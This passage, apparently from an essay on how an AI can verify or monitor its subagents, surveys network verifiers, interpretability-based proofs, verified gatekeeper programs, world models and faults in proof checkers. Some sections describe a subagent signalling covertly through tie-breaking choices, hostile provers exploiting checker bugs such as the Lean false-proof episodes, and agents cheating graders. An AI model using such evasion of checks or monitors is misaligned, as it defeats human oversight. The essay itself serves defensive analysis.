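| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable for a whole range of positions and speeds | 116 seconds |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of full brightness does not change the label | 100 seconds |
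| Medium-sized image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels do not change the label | 100 seconds |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Changing some or all of the 150,528 pixel values does not change the label | 20 minutes on average |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems in the main track (3,164 of 3,373), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But researchers had chosen the problems and time limits with these tools in mind. One benchmark, for instance, used a single larger network in place of a tree of several because switching between networks was awkward to verify. The vision transformers had only two or three layers and labelled about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

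Verification has still improved considerably since 2017, when some of the original aircraft problems took days and a few never finished. AI is also speeding up the writing of verifiers. Researchers used Anthropic's coding agent to build Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems settled, in two months.

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, although the winner did so only once. A principal that accepts a tool's answer therefore trusts a large, complicated program instead of a small proof checker. Ladner and colleagues hope future competitions will require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

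Making a network easy to verify can also make it worse at its job. One of the benchmarks uses six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. One design labelled 84% of test pictures correctly when trained to withstand brightness changes of up to 2/255. When it was trained for changes of up to 8/255, that fell to 57%, and the verifier could confirm a correct and robust label for only 35%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. An AI that insists on verified networks would get worse inspections as a result.

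The subagents that developers use today are much larger. Judging by its name, Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion weights, about 200 times as many as VGG16 and more than 350,000 times as many as either vision transformer. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as much smaller than the leading open models. The difference in what people want to prove is at least as large. Showing that a label stays the same after a slight change in brightness is very different from showing that an agent never favours a supplier.

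Small verified networks might still protect larger ones. One version of the sentence classifier in the table is meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Its proposers suggest using verified networks like this to screen what reaches a larger system. But a language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof starts from those numbers. It covers regions around known sentences and their paraphrases, so a new way of asking the same question may fall outside them.

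A principal could also accept a weaker guarantee. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to prove limits on the probability of rare unsafe outputs. Suppose an AI could show that each of the buying program's choices has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being seriously wrong. A program that makes 2,000 choices an hour could still average about 18 serious mistakes a year. And if the limit assumes typical inputs, it does not cover messages a supplier writes to mislead the model.

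### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

General-purpose verifiers don't use information about how a particular network does its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first working out how the network does its task. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They studied one of these networks and found that it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to.

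There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could also run every network on all of them and compare the results.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's structure to check far fewer inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the discovery about attention | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on a theorem that if a network with this simple structure is right on certain inputs containing at most three different numbers, it is also right on the inputs that mix them. The third proof saves more work by treating all the numbers well below the largest as if they were whichever one would most interfere with a correct answer.

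*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. If the explanation is wrong or poor, the bound is low but still true. A subagent's builder could therefore supply the explanation, and the principal would not need to trust it, as with proof-carrying code.

However, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. A proof of 95.3% accuracy allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, although these networks gave about 13,000 on average. Such a proof would not rule out a subagent that did something disastrous on one input in a thousand.

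The shorter proofs are weaker because every approximation leaves an error, and the proof has to cover the case where the errors combine in the worst way. Suppose each of ten layers could be off by 10%. If all the errors pushed in the same direction, the result could be off by about 160%. If they were random, they would mostly cancel, and the result would typically be off by about 30%. Even in a single layer, when Gross and colleagues simplified each part of the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error became so large that the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. One remedy they suggest is to settle for estimates based on typical errors.

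Later work has extended the method to other parts of networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a kind of layer that the first networks lacked, in a model that adds numbers as if on a clock face. The layer in effect adds up the areas of many rectangles, whose widths and heights come from the trained weights. Using this explanation, a prover can aim for work that grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, whereas brute-force work grows with their product. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how someone could in principle build such a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features. It also derives the error that arises when several features affect the same unit, which the proof would have to allow for.

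For language models, researchers are still trying to prove that explanations of the model are accurate. They often train a second, more readable network to imitate one layer of the model, then give its features labels that people can understand. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how fragile these labels can be. In one example, replacing words with synonyms changed the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen culture to ones about workplace culture. An AI that monitored its subagents through such features could miss a dangerous plan because of how the plan was worded.

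They then used verifiers to prove a limit on how far the readable network can differ from the corresponding layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Retraining the readable network with verification in mind cut the proven limit for one layer by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the twenty strongest features were certain to remain among the strongest after rewording. GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

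Ladner and Althoff hope to join the proofs for single layers into a proof about the whole model. This requires every possible output of one layer to fall within the range of inputs that the next layer's proof covers. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, that range was about five times too small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds that the shape of the range matters too. Its certificates could not distinguish two parts of a tiny language model when the range was a simple ball around each input, but they could when the range followed the way paraphrases vary.

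### Turning a network into a program

Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to avoid these difficulties by translating what networks learn into ordinary code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark co-wrote, describes a tool that does this for small networks that read their input one item at a time. The tool reduces the network to a machine with a limited number of states, searches for short formulas that describe how the machine moves between them, and writes the result in Python. It solved 32 of 62 simple tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not.

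Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, did something similar for small transformers. Under a simplifying assumption about one of the network's operations, they can translate the whole network exactly, but the resulting program is enormous. The program for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string had 16,201,616 lines. After they removed everything that made little difference to the output, three lines remained, which count the letters and pick the most common.

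The method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks for which some network had learned a rule that held for inputs longer than those it was trained on. It worked on nine of fourteen similar formal-language tasks, and it failed on networks that had not learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, although parts of one might. *Weights to Code* (2026) also extracts readable programs, but from a specially modified transformer, so its method does not directly help with ordinary networks.

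Huang and colleagues counted a program as a success if it agreed with the network on at least 90% of random inputs. A network could therefore still misbehave on many inputs where the program does not. Testing more inputs may not help, because cryptographic results related to those Großmann cites show that some models can have behaviour that no efficient test detects.

But the principal can run the extracted program and discard the network. The proof then only has to cover the program, which is short and readable. If the translation missed something, the principal loses some of the network's skill, but the proof still holds. This works well wherever a short program can do the job, though an AI could often have written such a program without training a network.

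Language models can now read some networks directly. Goworek and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, without training it. Two models then translated the weights into Python without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The network has only 20,486 weights, so a verifier could perhaps prove the match instead of testing it. But the network was easy to read because Astra had apparently planned a set of rules first and used only 815 of the weights, while a trained network uses nearly all of them.

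Astra did less well on networks with a hidden fault. In all ten runs, it picked out from the weights alone a small language model that someone had poisoned during training. It picked out one poisoned after training in seven of ten runs. It never found what triggered the bad behaviour or described the behaviour. An AI could use this ability to decide which subagents to inspect more closely, but that is monitoring, and it proves nothing about the subagents that pass.

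### A learned adviser behind a verified program

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, doubts that better tools would solve the problem. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large to verify, and that proofs are irrelevant to real models if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. However, PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

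The more serious objection is that an AI that refused to use learned components would do worse than a rival that accepted them, wherever machine learning outperforms explicit, verified software. Developers could avoid unverifiable networks by building everything from such software, and people should use it where it works better. But Hatfield-Dodds does not expect it to beat machine learning at the things machine learning does best.

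The experiments by Goworek and colleagues give some support to each side. In Breakout, a program by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 580, fairly close to the 679 they cite for a well-trained network, though the two set-ups may differ. But to recognise handwritten digits, Astra had to design a network's weights from its general knowledge of what digits look like, and its networks got about 50% right, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design. Unlike handwriting, Breakout has a few clear rules that a programmer can state. A buying program's work includes both kinds of task, since comparing prices is easy to program and judging from a supplier's emails whether it will deliver on time is not.

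The best reply to Hatfield-Dodds is that an AI can keep the network as an adviser and give a small verified program the authority to act. This is close to requiring a proof for each action, except that the program does the checking and the network does not have to produce a proof.

Suppose the program collects five quotes and buys the cheapest suitable part unless the network recommends a cheaper offer for the same part. The AI can prove that the program never pays more than the lowest quote for a suitable part, however large or badly trained the network is.

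This does not prove that the advice is good. If the cheapest quote is 100, a network that searches very little and finds the part for 99 passes the same check as one that searches thoroughly and finds it for 90.

The check must also be something written code can do. Code can easily compare two prices, but deciding whether a part is suitable may require interpreting a supplier's description, and deciding whether it arrived intact may require examining a photograph. If the verified program uses another network for these judgments, it depends on output that nobody has proved correct, like the hotel ratings in the travel contract.

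A network can misuse even choices that don't affect whether its output passes the check. If eight suppliers offer the same price, the network could always favour one of them. It could also use its choice to send a message to anyone who sees the orders, at three bits per order. The program could prevent both by choosing among equal offers at random, but it could not then use the network's assessment of which supplier is most reliable.

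Hatfield-Dodds also points out that a tool that only answers questions becomes an agent once someone adds a simple loop that carries out its answers. A verified program that accepts almost any advice is little more than such a loop. With stricter checks, the written rules determine more of the decisions and the network contributes less, which brings back the competitive disadvantage. The right balance depends on how much harm one bad decision can do. The AI can use loose checks on a network that recommends where to buy bolts, because a bad order wastes a little money, but it would need much stricter checks on a network that can turn off the factory's cooling system.

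## Environments and machinery the proof does not cover

Even a strict check on a subagent relies on assumptions about what happens after the subagent acts. Suppose the buying program has a limit of 1,000 and has already spent 940. It wants to order goods quoted at 55. The proof that it stays within its limit assumes that prices rise by at most 5% between order and payment, so before each order the program checks that

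amount spent + 1.05 × quote ≤ 1,000.

The worst case that the proof covers is 940 + 57.75 = 997.75, so the program places the order. The price then rises by 10%, which makes the bill 60.50 and brings total spending to 1,000.50, over the program's limit.

The proof is still correct, but a market where prices jump by 10% is not in E, the set of environments the model allows. Outside E, the theorem does not limit how much the program might overspend.

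The AI could prove the limit for a larger set of environments, but the program would then have to turn down more orders.

| Price rise the proof allows for | Largest order with 60 left | Order quoted at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.00 | Accepted |
| 5% | 57.14 | Accepted |
| 10% | 54.54 | Refused |
| 50% | 40.00 | Refused |

Without any assumption about prices, the program could never buy anything. It is usually better to make the assumption true by using a payment system that rejects bills above a set amount, as already suggested for surcharges.

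A loss from something the model leaves out is an agency cost only if the AI would have avoided it by acting itself. If the AI had placed this order, it would probably have met the same price rise. It might have avoided the loss if it knew something the buying program did not, such as a strike at the supplier's main competitor. Some losses will be agency costs, because a small subagent knows less than the AI that built it.

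### Proofs that depend on other subagents

Much of a subagent's environment may consist of other subagents. The AI can then use assume-guarantee reasoning, proving each part correct under stated assumptions about the others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) recommends this kind of decomposition for AI systems, with "interface contracts" that specify what each component may assume about those it interacts with.

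Suppose one program places orders and another pays the bills. The AI proves two statements:

- if every payment so far was at most 5% above its quote, the buying program's next order keeps the worst-case total within the limit and carries a genuine quote;
- if every order so far carried a genuine quote, the payment program's next payment is at most 5% above that quote.

Each program's proof relies on the other program meeting its guarantee. The reasoning is sound and not circular, because each proof assumes the other's guarantee only up to a given step and establishes its own program's guarantee through the next step. Before the first step, neither program has broken its guarantee. The first program to break its guarantee would have to do so after the other had met its own at every earlier step, and the first program's proof rules that out.

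The same method does not work for guarantees that something will get done. If the buying program will order once the payment program has reserved the money, and the payment program will reserve the money once an order arrives, both can wait forever without violating their guarantees. To rule out shirking, the AI also has to prove that some part acts without waiting for the rest.

Subagents also affect one another through the outside world, where no contract connects them. Suppose past data show that prices rarely rise by more than 5% before payment, and the AI verifies 200 buying programs on that assumption. Each order for bearings raises their price by 0.1%, which is too little to notice when only one program is buying. But 48 orders raise it by almost 5%, and if all 200 programs order at about the same time, it rises by 22%. All 200 proofs are still correct, but they rely on an assumption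 that the programs' combined orders have made false.

The AI can fix this by writing a shared allowance of 48 orders into the contracts. Most of the programs would then have to wait their turn, and the AI would have to divide the allowance again whenever it added a program.

Outsiders also adapt to the programs they deal with. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, so that earlier safety figures no longer hold. A supplier that learns the buying program accepts a 5% increase has a reason to add 5% to every bill. The program would stay within its limit, but the AI would pay more for everything. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that powerful AI will create situations unlike those in the past.

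### Why hard search finds the model's mistakes

A subagent that compares many options can make a rare modelling error common. Suppose the proof assumes that no supplier adds more than 5% to its quote. Honest suppliers quote 100 and charge 100, but 1% of suppliers quote 95 and then add 10%, for a final bill of 104.50. A program that picks a supplier at random chooses one that breaks the assumption 1% of the time. A program that takes the lowest quote does so about 5% of the time with five quotes, 63% with a hundred, and 99% with five hundred.

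The program in this example is only doing what the AI asked. The more thoroughly it searches, the more often it chooses an offer outside the model, because the offers that break the assumption also look best. A hostile subagent could look for such offers on purpose, and a trained one might learn to prefer them if its training score counted quotes rather than final bills.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification for a strong planner has to be very accurate, because intense optimisation exposes its gaps. The same seems true of environment models, since a planner that relies on a model will favour plans that the model scores too highly.

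Caution helps, but it also makes the program reject some good offers. Suppose the AI assumes that an unknown supplier's bill may be 20% above the quote. The offer of 95 then counts as 114, and the program prefers a familiar supplier whose quote of 100 counts as 105. But it also rejects an honest newcomer who quotes 90, because that counts as 108.

### Whether anyone can model the physical world

Sceptics with an engineering background doubt that anyone can write an adequate formal model of the physical situations in which AI systems will act. They point out that existing proofs about machines cover much less than people tend to assume. For the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to rule out errors in part of the onboard computer's design, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the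 risk of losing a Mars mission, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of that risk. Self-driving cars also have no proof that they won't crash, despite enormous investment.

Proofs are even harder to write for living things. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that synthesise DNA to require a proof of safety, which would have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence could do to people. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The sceptics conclude that proofs about AI in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations over short periods.

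Defenders of provably safe systems reply that people can design machines whose safety is provable, so nobody needs to model arbitrary situations, just as nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs. They argue that known physics already accounts for practically everything in daily life, and that each branch of engineering has its own models and design rules. A proof that a bridge follows those rules would be useful because anyone could check it without trusting the engineer.

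But the bridge example can also support the sceptics. Design rules for bridges work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could probably obey every rule and still build in a fatal weakness. This is a serious problem for a principal that suspects its subagents, and the same one it has with the suppliers who quote 95.

Complete laws of physics don't help much either, because no one can use them in practice to predict whether a supplier will go bankrupt. A principal also can't easily prove that a subagent will do no damage elsewhere. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown fault in another company's database, and ruling this out would require a model of that database, including the fault.

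The defenders seem right about equipment the AI designs and encloses itself, such as a sealed machine with few moving parts, but the sceptics are right about markets and people, which make up most of a buying program's environment.

### Making the model part of the guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, respond to this difficulty by making the assumptions explicit. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, combines a specification and a verifier with a model of the environment, which they call a world model. The verifier can produce a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure.

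Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked. Near the bottom is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher up are models that human experts have fully audited, and then models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. At the top, no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. Engineers can write models by hand for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a machine may have to learn the model for something like the world economy.

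In their proposal, the model can allow a whole set of behaviours instead of predicting exactly what people will do. The verifier then has to prove safety for every behaviour in the set. The 5% assumption works this way, since it covers every price path that stays below the ceiling.

To the objection that the world is too complex, they reply first that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a program provably stays safe for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The program then stays safe in reality with probability at least

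(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, the bound is 99.9% for a thousand steps. But a buying program that makes 2,000 choices an hour takes a million steps in three weeks, and the bound falls to 37%. The true figure may be much higher, because many modelling errors do no harm. However, the AI has to know ε, and an ε measured on typical purchases is too low for a program that searches for unusually cheap ones.

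They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a planner needs good predictions only for the route it chooses, while a verifier has to cover every route the system could take. The planner's knowledge may also be spread across neural-network weights in a form that nobody can turn into a formal model.

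Their last reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and in a world model these are at least written down. I think this is the proposal's real strength. The AI can look up the 5% figure, question it and compare it with this week's prices, which it cannot do with an assumption that is only implicit in training data.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this approach. Dalrymple launched its programme in mid-2024. The original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in physical applications, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped a funding call for specialised machine-learning work because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the abilities it needed.

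*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof, and makes cybersecurity the first application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has dropped a planned second call for physical applications and is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The programme, which Ammann now directs, ends in late 2027. Earlier projects will run to completion, including one that models pharmaceutical supply chains, which is close to the buying program's job. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in that industry.

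ARIA attributes its change of course to the speed of AI progress and the fading prospect of international agreement on gatekeepers. It does not say that modelling the physical world proved too hard, so the change is only weak evidence for the sceptics. For now, the programme will mostly test its methods on software, where the environment is largely other software, and physical systems remain a later aim.

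### Faults at the edge of verified software

Proofs can also fail to cover important parts of a software environment. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and feeding the systems faulty network traffic and disk errors.

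Eleven bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools, two of which could report success for an incorrect program. The faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long. One system's proof assumed a reliable network, but the connecting code sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them, so a repeated message could overwrite new data with old. Another system assumed that a request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when it did not.

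Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. They found none, although mature unverified systems have many. The proofs had worked, and the remaining bugs came from assumptions about how the rest of the machine behaved. The three systems were research prototypes and are a small sample, but the pattern has held since.

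*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a programmer's April 2026 test of lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent would not know the code was verified, then had the agent attack it. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the library 105 million times on automatically varied inputs.

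It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. It also found a way to crash lean-zip's archive parser, which nobody had verified. When given a tiny file whose listed size was several exabytes, the parser tried to reserve that much memory. The lack of memory faults in the verified code is probably due partly to the Lean language, which prevents most of them even in code without proofs.

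The environment also includes hardware. In *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) recalls that formal proofs did not protect against Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that let programs read data they should not see. The processors did not work as the models of them assumed.

Researchers can extend a proof to cover more of the system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form, so the proofs do not rely on trusting the compiler. Ammann notes that verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of which was a crewed helicopter. An AI that verifies its subagents should therefore expect the remaining faults to be concentrated in the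 connecting code, and should do most of its testing there.

### Trusting the checker when the prover is hostile

A bug in a proof checker rarely matters if everyone submitting proofs is honest, because an honest proof is unlikely to trigger it. But a subagent that must prove its own actions safe, and cannot find a real proof, has an incentive to search for a bug that would make the checker accept an invalid one.

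Lean accepted false proofs in 2026. On 22 July, Lean (2026) announced a repair for a fault that a researcher had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days later, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Both Lean and a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, had accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that each program accepted the proof because of a different, unrelated fault. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report, and Lean's notice of 28 July (2026) urged anyone who might face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

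Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as a reason to doubt independent checkers. Paulson knew of no case of one catching a false proof that the main checker had passed, and compared them to a spare car that is towed everywhere and breaks down at the same moment as the first. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI-assisted search had found several more mistakes in Lean's checker and that nanoda caught all of them. This largely answers Paulson, although the mistakes were found by people looking for weaknesses, not through someone's attempt to pass off a false theorem.

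How much a second checker helps depends on whether its faults are independent of the first checker's. If a hostile subagent has an independent 1% chance of knowing a usable flaw in each checker, it can fool both in only 1 in 10,000 cases. But programmers copy each other's designs, so their checkers can share faults. Lean4Lean, another checker, shared the fault behind the Collatz episode because it closely followed the official program.

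A checker with its own correctness proof is a better remedy. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* reports that the effort to verify the Lean4Lean checker had already exposed one such fault. By October, Lean came with four additional checkers, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Claude had written one of them, con-leche, and proved under close human supervision that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent if a standard form of set theory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable.

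That proof does not cover the compiler and runtime that con-leche needs, and the lean-zip test showed that Lean's runtime can contain serious faults. The developers therefore also wrote a version in Rust and proved that it follows the same method. A hostile proof would now have to exploit the same weakness in two separate sets of supporting software. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in 100 seconds, so using it adds little time to a proof. However, de Moura says the current way of running outside checkers does not scale to the largest projects, which exceed 13 million lines.

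The principal also has to check what a proof relies on. Lean lets a proof settle some steps by running compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. The security company Trail of Bits used a mismatch in this feature, since repaired, to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*). Lean lists the extra assumption on request, so a gate could refuse every proof that has it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run some tests on AI-written Lean code before taking "checked in Lean" as a sign that a theorem is correct.

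Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). This is mildly reassuring, but agents in other studies have weakened definitions and tried to cheat graders when an honest proof was hard to find. Attacking the checker would be a natural next step for a subagent trained to get proofs accepted.

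### Watching the assumptions

An AI can also check whether the environment still fits the model while the subagent is running. For the order quoted at 55, the payment program could compare the bill with the quote before paying. Since the bill was 60.50 and the proof allowed only 57.75, the program would withhold the payment and refer the decision to the principal. The limit of 1,000 would hold even though the assumption had failed.

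Dalrymple and colleagues include such monitors in their design for a self-driving car. If conditions fall outside the range the model covers, the car hands over to a backup system with a simpler specification and weaker assumptions. Ammann lists the same idea among ARIA's goals, as an extra layer of defence.

A monitor is useful only if it detects a violated assumption in time to act. It can check a bill before the AI pays, but if the goods have arrived and the AI is legally required to pay, the alarm comes too late. Assumptions about frequencies take longer to check. If a proof assumes that 1% of deliveries arrive late and the true rate rises to 2%, the AI needs about 1,500 deliveries to tell the two rates apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction. A monitor cannot check some assumptions at all, such as the absence of an undiscovered processor flaw.

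The program also needs something safe to do after the alarm. A buying program can stop buying for an hour with little harm, but a program that controls the factory's cooling cannot just stop. It needs a backup controller, and the proof about the backup relies on its own environment model.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes going further, with agents that correct the model as they learn and keep it in a form suitable for verification. This would stop the same surprise from causing an alarm every day. But each correction changes the set E, so the AI has to prove its subagents safe again. Until it does, it must either pause them or run them without a valid guarantee.

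In Jensen and Meckling's terms, all this is monitoring, even though the AI is watching suppliers and prices more than the subagent. In the earlier purchasing example, a full audit cost 3 per purchase and a central decision cost 5. Suppose the monitor costs 0.2 per purchase and refers every alarm to the centre. If a share q of purchases sets off an alarm, the cost per purchase is

0.2 + 5q.

In a calm market where 2% of purchases trigger an alarm, this cost is 0.3, a tenth of the cost of auditing. If erratic prices raise the alarm rate to 30%, the cost rises to 1.7, and above 56% the AI would do better to return to audits. These figures slightly overstate what delegation adds, because an AI that did its own buying would also check the bill before paying. They exclude losses that occur when assumptions no monitor can observe turn out to be false.
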